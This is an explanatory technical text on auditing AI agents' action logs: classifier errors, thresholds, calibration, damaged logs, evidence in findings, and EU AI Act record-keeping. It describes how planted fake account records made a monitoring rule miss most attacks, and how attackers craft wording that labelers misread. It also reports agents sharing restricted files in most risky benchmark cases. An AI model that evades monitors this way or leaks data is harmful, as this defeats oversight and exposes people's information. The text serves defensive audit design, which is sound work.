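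## How classifier errors change audit verdicts

Every classifier gets some facts wrong, even with careful training. Depending on the form of the rule, an error can lead the auditor to accuse an agent that followed the rule or clear one that broke it.

### False alarms and missed violations

Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent must never send payroll data outside the company. If the labeler marks a harmless message as a leak, the auditor raises a false alarm. If it overlooks a real leak, the auditor misses a violation. The effects are reversed for approvals in Rule A. Marking a message as an approval when it isn't one hides a violation, and overlooking a real approval causes a false alarm, as happened earlier at a threshold of 0.75.

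Changing the threshold therefore affects the two rules differently. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the manager's reply, which scores 0.7, no longer counts as approval, so the payment goes from satisfying Rule A to violating it. Under the payroll rule, the same change can only remove reports. An organization that raised every threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, hoping to make fewer accusations, would report fewer leaks but more unapproved payments.

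The same error in a predicate can have opposite effects under different rules. Suppose the company also requires the agent to pay every approved invoice within 30 days. A false approval then makes the agent appear to have neglected an invoice, but under Rule A it hides an unapproved payment. No threshold for "approves the payment" is cautious under both rules, so the auditor should store the score and apply a separate threshold for each rule.

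Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, report a large gain from separate thresholds in a simulation where a robot stacks objects on a table. The labeler's F1 score rose from 0.28 with one fixed threshold to 0.68 with a threshold of 0.5 for "on top of" and 0.3 for relations such as "left of". F1 measures how accurate the labels are, but it doesn't account for which errors do more harm in a particular rule.

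### How errors add up in a long log

If a labeler independently makes an error at 1 percent of steps, the chance of at least one error in a 200-step log is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The best models in Alamdari and colleagues' TextWorld test had about this error rate. If every error is a false report of a leak, an auditor that applies the payroll rule will flag 87 percent of the agents that never leaked anything. Keeping that figure to 2 percent would require a labeler that makes only about one such error in 10,000 steps.

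Errors don't usually occur independently, because a labeler tends to misread similar messages in similar ways. Suppose 5 percent of logs come from a department where managers write in an unfamiliar shorthand. The labeler gets 20 percent of the steps in those logs wrong and makes no errors elsewhere. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but only 5 percent of logs contain errors, about 40 each. Reviewers see far fewer false alarms overall than they would if errors were independent, but they can hardly trust any verdict about that department.

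Labeling errors that share a cause also make repeated violations harder to catch. If an agent leaks payroll data five times and the labeler overlooks each leak independently with a probability of 0.1, it will overlook all five only once in 100,000 cases. If a shared cause means it either catches all five or misses all five, it will miss them in one case out of ten. Shared causes also reduce the benefit of adding labelers. When three labelers each make independent errors 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. If they always make the same errors, as three prompts to one model might, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, as often as a single labeler.

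### From a confusion matrix to a verdict

A confusion matrix records how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses one to calculate how often a whole system satisfies a linear temporal logic (LTL) rule.

In Badithela and colleagues' example, a car approaches a stretch of sidewalk and must stop beside it if a pedestrian is there, but not otherwise. At every step, a classifier labels the sidewalk as "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the car's controller treats the label as true. The researchers turn this into a Markov chain. For each state of the car and each label the classifier might give, they look up the state that the controller would choose next. They add the label's probability, taken from the confusion matrix,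 to the probability of that move. A standard program can then calculate the probability that the car satisfies the rule.

The results can be very different from the classifier's accuracy. In one version, the classifier recognizes a pedestrian 10 times out of 15, mistakes the pedestrian for an object twice and reports an empty sidewalk three times. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 has to slow down at every step, so it stops in time only if the classifier outputs "pedestrian" or "object" nine times in a row and then "pedestrian" at the last step. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. A car with a top speed of 1 can stop in one step, so it can recover from earlier errors.

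An auditor's labels change the formula that progression carries from step to step, though they can't change what the agent did, because the log is already finished. The same method can track that formula instead of the car. Suppose an agent exchanges 20 messages with a manager and then makes a large payment. The labeler finds 90 percent of real approvals and wrongly marks 2 percent of other messages as approvals.

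If the manager never approved the payment, the auditor should report a violation of Rule A. But the labeler has a 0.02 chance of wrongly marking each message as an approval, and a single such error permanently sets the formula to "satisfied". Over 20 messages, the chance that the auditor misses the violation is therefore 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. If one of the 20 messages was a real approval, the auditor raises a false alarm only if the labeler misses it and marks none of the other 19. The chance of this is 0.1 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 0.07.

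Now suppose a higher threshold lowers both rates, so the classifier finds 70 percent of real approvals and wrongly marks 0.2 percent of other messages.

| Threshold | Real approvals found | Other messages marked as approvals | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 2% | 33% | 7% |
| Higher | 70% | 0.2% | 4% | 29% |

The figures are invented, but they show how a 2 percent error rate on single messages can hide a third of the violations. Badithela and colleagues found a similar trade-off for the car. When the classifier recognized more pedestrians but also made more false detections, the car became more likely to stop when it should and more likely to stop beside an empty sidewalk. They conclude that maximizing either precision or recall cannot satisfy all the requirements.

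Their method assumes that the true state of the sidewalk stays the same and that the classifier's errors are independent from step to step. If all 20 messages contain the same ambiguous phrase, the labeler may misread all of them or none, and neither 0.33 nor 0.07 will be correct. The result also depends on what actually happened in the log, so to calculate an overall error rate, the auditor must know how common each kind of log is.

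Conformance checking, which compares business records with a model of the intended process, offers another way to handle uncertain labels. It counts the fewest edits that would make the log fit the process model. If that model allows ordinary messages at any point, the example log needs no edits when step 3 is an approval and one edit, an inserted approval, when it isn't. If the classifier's score of 0.7 is read as the probability that step 3 is an approval, the expected number of edits is 0.3. This measure can distinguish an agent that skipped one check from an agent that skipped ten, but it will be wrong if the 0.7 is wrong.

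### Which verdicts survive a damaged log

The log itself can also introduce wrong facts if the logging system loses an entry, records it twice or stores two entries in the wrong order. In *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) studied monitors that receive data over unreliable connections. One of their examples is the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose messages reach Earth out of order and sometimes days late. They call a verdict trustworthy under a given kind of damage if that damage can't have made it wrong. They also prove that a verdict trustworthy after one instance of the damage remains trustworthy after any number of instances.

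Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, express these ideas in a logic with four kinds of damage: loss, repetition, a swap of neighboring entries, and corruption. Corruption replaces the predicates at one step with any others, so it includes labeling errors. Their definitions imply the following for the payroll rule and for the LTL version of Rule A:

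| Damage | Trustworthy verdicts, payroll rule | Trustworthy verdicts, Rule A |
|---|---|---|
| Lost entry | "Violated" | None |
| Repeated entry | All | All |
| Neighboring entries swapped | All | "Undecided" |
| Corrupted entry | None | None |

Losing an entry can't create a leak, so a report of a leak remains correct. Under Rule A, the lost entry might have been the approval, in which case "violated" is wrong, or an earlier payment, in which case "satisfied" is wrong. A swap can reverse the order of an adjacent approval and payment. In the example log, step 4 lies between the approval and the payment, so it would take two swaps to change the verdict.

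A small change to a rule can make it more sensitive to errors in the log. The stricter version of Rule A requires a new approval after every payment, so if the log records one payment twice, the agent appears to have made a second payment without approval. The auditor can prevent this by keeping only one entry for each payment number before applying the rule.

Neither rule gives a trustworthy verdict when labels are corrupted, but an auditor can still draw conclusions from counts if it knows the maximum number of errors. If at most two entries in a log have wrong labels and the labeler marks three leaks, at least one leak must be real. Ferguson and colleagues prove that this is the most sensitive test that never raises a false alarm. But it can miss an agent that leaked only once or twice, and a log with no marked leaks could still contain two real ones.

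A classifier's error rate also doesn't limit how many errors it can make in one log. If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of error, about a third of 200-step logs will contain more than two errors. Allowing for six errors would cover more than 99 percent of logs, but the auditor would then report an agent only after the classifier had marked seven leaks.

A second record of the same events helps more. Suppose the agent's log may have one pair of neighboring entries swapped, and the accounting system's log may have one wrong entry. If both logs show an approval, then a payment, then a receipt, and each step has only one of these events, Ferguson and colleagues' result guarantees that the approval came before the payment, which neither log could establish alone.

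### Rare violations and false reports

Even an auditor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if few agents break the rules. Suppose it examines 10,000 logs, 50 of which contain a violation. It detects 90 percent of the violations and raises false alarms on 2 percent of the other logs.

| | Logs | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 50 | 45 |
| Without a violation | 9,950 | 199 |

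Only 45 of the 244 reports, or 18 percent, are correct. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of logs with a violation, the share of correct reports is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Detecting every violation would raise this share only to 20 percent. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.2 percent instead would raise it to 69 percent. When violations are rare, a designer usually gains more from removing false alarms than from catching the last few violations.

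Test results can hide this problem because researchers usually include many violations in their test sets. Half the logs in ShieldAgent's benchmark contain a violation, and its results there imply that it detects about 87 percent of violations and that about 95 percent of its reports are correct. With the same error rates on the 10,000 logs above, about 8 percent of its reports would be correct.

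Showing that a false-alarm rate is low enough also takes many clean logs. If an auditor raises no false alarms on 500 clean logs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That rate would produce about 60 false reports among the 10,000 logs, more than the number of real violations. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 percent takes about 1,500 clean logs with no false alarms.

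Because an audit happens after the event, the organization can run a second, more expensive check on just the 244 reports. If the second check rejects 90 percent of the false reports and keeps all the real ones, about 20 false reports remain and the share of reports that are correct rises to 69 percent. This works only if the two checks tend to make different mistakes.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

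If the auditor keeps the scores and calculates the probability of a verdict, that probability is only as good as the scores. To test them, people can label a sample of facts, group the facts by score, and compare the average score in each group with the share that are true. Suppose the accounts department does this for 1,000 messages:

| Scores | Messages | Average score | Real approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
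| Below 0.5 | 600 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 55% |
| Above 0.8 | 200 | 0.95 | 90% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Here it is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.052. The gap in the middle group, which includes the manager's reply, is much larger, at 0.15.

The simplest correction is to replace each score with the share of real approvals in its group. The manager's reply then scores 0.55 instead of 0.7, and the probability that the agent violated Rule A rises from 0.3 to 0.45. The 0.55 comes from only 200 messages, so its margin of error is about 0.07.

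Temperature scaling needs less data because it adjusts only one number, T. It divides the model's raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no fact, PL-Guard's formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−((z_T − z_F)/T)),

where z_T and z_F are still the raw scores for True and False. The designer picks the T that best fits the labeled sample. With T = 2, a score of 0.7 falls to 0.60 and a score of 0.95 to 0.81. No score crosses 0.5, so an auditor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each fact will reach exactly the same verdicts as before. The correction matters only if the auditor uses another threshold or carries the scores through the rules.

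Even when the probabilities assigned to individual facts are well calibrated, the verdict probabilities can be badly calibrated if the rule engine treats related facts as independent. The organization should also check the verdict probabilities against the judgments of human reviewers. This takes much more work because violations can be rare. If one log in 200 contains a violation, a random sample of 1,000 logs will include only about five such logs.

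### Leaving a verdict undecided

An auditor doesn't have to reach a verdict whenever a fact is uncertain. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) note that LTL monitors usually make the same closed-world assumption as Datalog, treating facts they don't observe as false. In their simulation, one rule forbids a rover at a nuclear facility from abandoning its mission unless it has detected gamma radiation. If the rover's sensor fails and it turns back, a standard monitor reports a violation.

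Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". When neither holds, the proposition is unknown, and the monitor can return an inconclusive verdict. They also let a designer group propositions that the monitor can't distinguish. An auditor could group "approves the payment" with "acknowledges the request" if the labeler often confuses them.

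For the accounts department, the auditor might treat an approval as known to be true if its score is 0.8 or more and known to be false if it is 0.2 or less. The manager's reply scores 0.7, so whether it is an approval is unknown. The rule engine therefore checks Rule A both ways. The result is "satisfied" with the approval and "violated" without it, so the auditor sends the payment to a person for review. If another message clearly approved the payment, both checks would return "satisfied" and nobody would need to review it.

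Trying both values of each unknown fact keeps the number of reviews manageable. If a fifth of facts fall in the unknown range and each log contains ten independent facts, 89 percent of logs will have at least one unknown fact, but a person needs to review only the logs where the unknown facts could change the verdict.

Conformal prediction is a way to set the unknown range from data. It produces a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set includes the correct answer. For a 90 percent guarantee, the accounts department could proceed as follows:

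1. People label 99 messages as approvals or not.
2. For each message, the auditor calculates 1 minus the score that the labeler gave to the correct answer.
3. It sorts these 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest, because 90 is 90 percent of 99 + 1. Suppose this number is 0.72.
4. For a new message, it keeps every answer that scores at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

The manager's reply scores 0.7 as an approval and 0.3 as anything else, so both answers stay in the set and the fact is unknown. A reply that scored 0.9 as an approval would leave only one answer. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores, but poor scores leave both answers in the set more often. It does require the new message to come from the same source as the 99 labeled messages, so that it could equally well have been one of them.

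The guarantee also holds only on average over all messages. If only 5 percent of messages are approvals, the sets could omit the correct answer for every approval and still include it for 95 percent of messages. Calibrating approvals and other messages separately fixes this, but the department then needs enough labeled examples of each.

Rules that use several facts weaken the guarantee further. When a verdict depends on two facts, each with a 90 percent guarantee, the chance that both sets are right may be as low as 80 percent, and with ten such facts no guarantee remains. A designer can avoid this by applying the method to the verdicts themselves, with whole logs as the labeled examples, but the main obstacle is then the shortage of real violations.

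### Setting the threshold by cost

Once the auditor has a probability of violation, the organization has to decide how high it must be before someone acts. Suppose a missed violation costs 19 times as much as an unnecessary review. If p is the probability of a violation, not reporting has an expected cost of 19p, and reporting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Reporting is cheaper when

19p > 1 − p, or p > 0.05.

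In the running example, the probability of violation is 0.3 for Rule A and 0.36 for Rule B. Both are above the threshold of 0.05, so both justify a review. With a threshold this low, many reports will be false. This doesn't mean that the auditor is faulty, because the threshold was set low on the assumption that missing a violation is much worse than making a false report.

A review is much less serious than a formal finding against an agent's operator. If a wrong finding does four times as much harm as a missed violation, the organization should make a finding only when p is above 0.8. It therefore needs at least two thresholds, and a person can review the cases between them. Wu and Yu's robot similarly takes a closer look when the labeler's confidence is too low to act on. They report that this improved success rates by 4.7 to 10 percent, depending on the scenario. An auditor could consult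 the purchase order or ask the manager.

The calculation assumes that the organization can review every log above the threshold. If it can't, it should start with the logs where a review is most likely to prevent serious harm, which may not be those with the highest probabilities. A 10 percent chance that an agent made an unapproved payment of $1 million may deserve attention before a 50 percent chance of an unapproved payment of $11,000.

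### When the agent behaves differently

All of these remedies use past data to judge new logs, so they become less reliable when the company replaces the agent's model, gives the agent new tools or assigns it to another department.

A classifier can give high scores to data unlike anything it was trained on. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a score of at least 0.95. If a labeler's errors on unfamiliar messages had similarly high scores, they would pass both the 0.8 threshold and the conformal test, and no person would see them.

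Temperature scaling helped in that test. When Cheng and colleagues set T = 3, rejecting every picture whose highest score was below 0.6 removed a large share of the clothing but few digits. The method is less useful for yes-or-no facts. With only two possible answers, a threshold of 0.6 after scaling rejects the same messages as a threshold of 0.77 before it, so scaling separates familiar from unfamiliar messages no better than raising the threshold would.

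Conformal prediction loses its guarantee because new messages no longer come from the same source as the labeled calibration sample. Gao's probe, whose threshold also came from the ranked scores of safe cases, raised nearly twice as many false alarms as intended. Attackers make this worse by looking for wording that the labeler mislabels, so the messages that matter most may be the least like the calibration sample.

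The probability of a violation at a given score depends on how often agents break the rules, even if the violations look the same as before. Suppose the organization calibrated its auditor on a test set where half of the logs contained violations. At a score of 0.9, the odds of a violation are 9 to 1. If only one log in 200 contains a violation in actual use, the odds fall to 9 × 0.005/0.995, a probability of about 0.04. That is below the 0.05 threshold, so the auditor shouldn't even request a review. The organization can make this correction if it knows the new violation rate, but it can often learn that rate only from an audit.

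An auditor can look for signs that its labeler is in unfamiliar territory. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that records which of a network's neurons were active for each training example. If a new input produces a pattern unlike any of these, the system flags it. They also list indirect checks for errors when nobody knows the correct answer:

- **Redundancy:** the auditor can compare the approval it found in a message with the approval recorded in the accounting system.
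- **Domain knowledge:** a manager can't have approved an invoice that hadn't arrived.
- **Consistency over time:** if the manager later asks why the agent paid, the labeler may have misread the earlier reply.

These checks can find some errors but can't measure how many remain. To measure that, people have to label a random sample of recent logs, including ones the auditor cleared. If they review only the logs the auditor reported, they will learn how many reports were false but not how many violations it missed.

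## What an audit finding can and cannot show

When an auditor reports a violation, the agent's operator may dispute it, so the report has to contain enough for someone else to check. Suppose the accounts department's auditor uses a threshold of 0.75 for approvals, which means that the five-step log violates Rule A. A complete finding could look like this, with invented dates and version numbers:

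| Part of the finding | Content |
|---|---|
| Log | Steps 1 to 5 of the agent's run on May 12 |
| Rule | Rule A, version 2, in force since March 1: a human must approve any payment above $10,000 beforehand |
| Verdict | Violated at step 5 |
| Facts from code | Step 5 pays invoice inv1; the amount is $14,000; steps 1, 2 and 4 are the agent's own actions, so they can't be human approvals |
| Fact from the labeler | Step 3 scores 0.7 for "approves the payment", below the threshold of 0.75 |
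| Labeler | Model version 4, prompt version 7 |
| What would reverse the verdict | A score of at least 0.75 for step 3, a threshold of 0.7 or lower, or an earlier approval that the log doesn't contain |

Most of this information comes from the rule engine's witness. To fill in the last row, the auditor can change the labeler's facts one at a time and reapply the rules. In this example, changing only one of the facts changes the result. For Rule B at a threshold of 0.5, removing either of the two facts that scored 0.6 would clear the agent, so the finding should list both.

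The labeler's version matters because a vendor may update the model. If step 3 scored 0.8 next month, a reviewer without the version number couldn't tell whether the log or the model had changed.

### Which parts someone else can reproduce

Anyone with the facts and the rule can reapply the rule and get the same verdict. Kekatos and colleagues showed this by checking the same rules against 483 recorded attacks on agents with four programs: their own, the monitor MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and an independent monitor, DejaVu. All four reported 347 violations. But they all read the same list of events, so a mistake in that list would have given all four the same wrong answer.

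The labeler's score is harder to check. If the organization has kept the model, the prompt and the settings, it can often reproduce the 0.7, though it may not be able to if a vendor has withdrawn the model. Even reproducing the score doesn't explain why the labeler gave it.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, separate three questions that an auditor asks about a decision:

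- Why did the agent carry out this activity at this point?
- What evidence did the agent consider, and how did it reach its judgment?
- Did the decision satisfy the formal constraints?

Their research agenda concerns industries such as drug manufacturing, where an agent might classify a contaminated delivery as a minor, major or critical problem. In their proposed design, a formal model of the process determines which activity comes next, a language model carries it out, and another component checks the result. An auditor can answer the first question exactly from the process model, and the third from the record of the checks. For the second, the auditor has only the language model's reasoning and its references to evidence, which may not match how it reached the answer.

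The accounts agent chooses its own steps, so even the first question has no exact answer for it. The finding on Rule A answers only the third question, and that answer depends on how the labeler read step 3. If the labeler is a language model, the auditor can ask it to explain the 0.7, but its explanation has the same weakness as the agent's own explanation. Rombach and colleagues suggest, as a research direction they have not tested, stating which parts of an explanation the system guarantees and which are a best effort. An auditor could do this by marking the rule's application as exact and any comment from the labeler as the model's own account.

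The auditor can test which words affect a score without relying on the model's explanation. For example, it could delete "once the order number checks out" from the manager's reply and score the message again. If the score rose from 0.7 to 0.95, the condition had probably been lowering it. This test doesn't show how the labeler combines the words.

### When the log lacks the evidence

The finding on Rule A shows that the log contains no message that the labeler counted as an approval. The manager could still have approved the payment by telephone.

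*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) notes that outsiders often cannot see an agent's prompts and reasoning because they are confidential. Its detector therefore uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. In the running example, this record would include the manager's reply only if it had arrived through a tool.

Kekatos and colleagues measured how much evidence public test logs contain. They wrote five general rules, which require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, moves money, sends data out, or changes a device or setting. They then applied the rules to logs from AgentDojo, R-Judge and STAC, a collection in which chains of harmless-looking tool calls end in a harmful one.

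| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Runs with an explicit approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, agent on GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 | 0 of 6,899 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | No harmless runs | 6 of 483 |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 | 2 of 571 |

Almost no run contained an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged nearly every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky keywords would have given the same verdicts on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97 percent of the successful attacks but also 79 percent of the harmless runs, because an agent working for a bank customer has to move money.

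They attribute the low detection rate on R-Judge to harm that lies in the meaning of a text, such as bad advice, which rules about action types can't detect. That may be only part of the reason, since ContrAgent's rules, which also rely on code alone, did much better on the same records. The five general rules were probably too crude for this collection.

The approvals are missing mainly because of how the tests were designed. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and has no chance to approve anything later. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 logs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy tells the agent to ask before it changes a booking or an order. In 52.5 percent of those logs, the user gave permission before the agent made a change. Rules about approval could therefore work on logs like these, but τ-bench has no attacks for them to detect.

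The three attack collections record the order of events but not their times, so an auditor couldn't use them to test a rule that approvals expire after 30 days. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to show that MonPoly can apply such rules. When they set a 24-hour limit on consent, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and reported one 48 hours after. Kekatos and colleagues recommend logging 12 fields for each event, including the time, who acted, where the information came from, which approval the action relied on, and the state of the system before and after.

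### Evidence that an attacker can plant

Some AgentDojo logs contain enough history for a more precise rule. Kekatos and colleagues changed the banking rule to flag a transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The new rule flagged 24 percent of harmless runs, down from 44 percent, and 70 percent of successful attacks, down from 79 percent. The test had only 25 harmless runs, but the improvement also appeared in logs from most of the other models.

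The new rule was easy to evade. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged log that named the attacker's account in the format of an account record, the rule missed 94 percent of the 403 attacks it had previously caught. They fixed this by counting a payee as known only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the rule flagged the same number of attacks and harmless runs as before. The fix doesn't help if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

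Both versions of the rule gave the same results on logs without planted lines, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness. A finding should therefore include the tool response or message that each fact came from, so that a reviewer can spot an approval that came from the invoice itself.

### Facts that the agent never saw

A complete log can still lack the facts a rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only human resources staff and managers may see. Nothing in the file's name or the tool's response reveals this, so the agent shares all three.

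Their benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 cases designed to lead to a violation and 60 similar safe ones. It covers eight kinds of violation:

- sharing a restricted file along with permitted ones
- sending a document to someone outside its permitted audience
- passing information from an internal conversation to an outsider
- sending out confidential details that the user typed into the chat
- combining documents from one session into a message that reveals too much
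- sending a confidential document to the outside party it concerns
- writing to someone who has left or whose contract has ended
- deleting or forwarding something important that looks routine

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic ran every case, producing 600 logs. When prompted to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, they committed a violation in 95 percent of the risky cases. Adding the general policy to the prompt reduced this to 41 percent, although the models still couldn't see which files or people the policy applied to.

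People then reviewed all 600 logs and changed 32 of the labels, or 5.3 percent. The original labels described what each case was designed to produce, but the agent avoided the violation in 14 logs from risky cases and committed one in 18 logs from supposedly safe cases.

Wu and Gong also built Sentinel, which checks actions against a knowledge graph of the organization's people, documents, projects and groups. The graph records facts such as who may see a document and whether a contact is still active. Before an agent sends a message, Sentinel makes a temporary copy of the graph, adds a link from every document the agent has read in that session to the recipient, and checks the copy against seven rules. If the agent has read an internal financial report and tries to email a summary to an outside partner, the new link breaks a rule and Sentinel blocks the message. Wu and Gong ran Sentinel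 on the finished logs, as an auditor would, and compared it with a simple filter that searches the visible text for signs such as dollar amounts and the word "salary".

| Method | Accuracy | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 68.8% | 122 of 304 | 5 |
| Sentinel | 93.0% | 267 of 304 | 5 |

The knowledge graph more than doubled the number of violations caught without adding false alarms. Wu and Gong built this filter only to show what the visible text reveals, and a commercial filter would probably have done better.

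Of Sentinel's 37 misses, 24 came from the risky cases and 13 from the safe ones. It therefore caught 262 of the 286 violations that the researchers had planned, but only 5 of the 18 unplanned ones. The unplanned group is small, but the difference suggests that the 93 percent partly reflects rules written for the same kinds of cases as those in the test. Without the human review, the 13 misses in safe cases would have counted as correct verdicts.

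The graph in these tests was also complete, which a real organization's records seldom are. In a separate test, Sentinel caught every violation when it had the full graph. Randomly removing a tenth of the people and documents reduced the share it caught to 87 percent on average, and removing half reduced it to 52 percent. These gaps caused no false alarms, so an organization might not notice that its graph was out of date.

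For Rule A, the missing fact might be the manager's spending limit. If the manager can approve payments only up to $10,000, a larger payment is unauthorized even if the reply was a clear yes. An auditor can look up the limit, but it needs the one that applied on the day of the payment. The finding should cite the record of that limit and the record's date.

### How people should check the auditor

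Reviewers need to sample cleared logs too, but they learn little from a small random sample when violations are rare. In the earlier example, the auditor flagged 244 of 10,000 logs and cleared 9,756. If reviewers checked 300 of those cleared logs and found no violations, up to 1 percent of the cleared logs could still contain one, at 95 percent confidence. That would be about 98 missed violations, compared with the 45 the auditor caught.

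Reviewers can learn more by sampling heavily where misses are most likely. Suppose 400 of the cleared logs contain an approval that barely passed the threshold. If they review 200 of these and find two violations, they can estimate that the 400 contain about four. They should still review some of the other cleared logs, because a labeler can also be wrong when its score is high.

Reviewers should judge each log before they see the auditor's verdict, which might influence them. At least two people should judge each difficult log independently. If they disagree because the predicate is unclear, the organization has to define it more clearly before anyone can say whether the labeler was right. Reviewers should also check the individual facts behind correct verdicts, since a labeler trained only on verdicts can produce a correct verdict from the wrong facts.

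For each error, the reviewer should record whether it arose in the log, the labeler or the rule, because each needs a different repair:

| Source of the error | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The manager approved by telephone and nobody recorded it | Require managers to approve payments through a tool that keeps a record |
| Labeler | It counts "Looks great, but hold off for now" as an approval | Correct the labeler and label the old logs again |
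| Rule | It lets the agent split one payment of $14,000 into two of $7,000 | Add up payments on the same invoice, from a stated date |

Kekatos and colleagues traced an error of this kind in their own study. Their program recognized approvals by searching tool names for words such as "ack", short for "acknowledge". These letters also occur in "slack", so the program treated tools such as "invite_user_to_slack" as approvals. Each of the 595 affected tool calls stopped the rules from flagging anything later in the same run. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of successful attacks flagged in the Slack tasks from 40 to 64 percent. The rule engine had applied the rules correctly throughout, so testing it would not have found the problem.

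They then found that the program also counted a tool as a payment when the tool only listed past transactions. Fixing this lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 32.5 to 29.3 percent. They made these corrections after seeing the first results and measured the effect on the same logs. An organization that repairs its auditor should also test it on new logs, because the repair may work only on the old ones.

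The people who wrote the rules shouldn't be the only reviewers. Rombach and colleagues describe a similar separation of duties in drug manufacturing, where the person who investigates a problem can't also approve the plan to correct it.

### What the law requires operators to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market, and oversee its operation. An operator still has to work out which fields would serve these purposes.

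The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* adds that this covers only logs under the organization's control and that other laws may set a different period. Six months may be too short for an audit. If someone disputes a finding after eight months and the organization has deleted the log, nobody can check what the manager wrote. The organization should therefore keep the relevant log with each finding.

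These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, for uses such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The National Law Review does not list paying invoices as a high-risk use, so Article 12 may never apply to the accounts agent.

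Recording tool calls may also not be enough where people and AI systems share the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture. The Act separately requires organizations to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems. IAPP advises that an organization chart doesn't prove such oversight. The organization needs to show who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers a review and where difficult cases go. For Rule A, it would need to record the manager's name and authority along with the words "Looks fine, go ahead".
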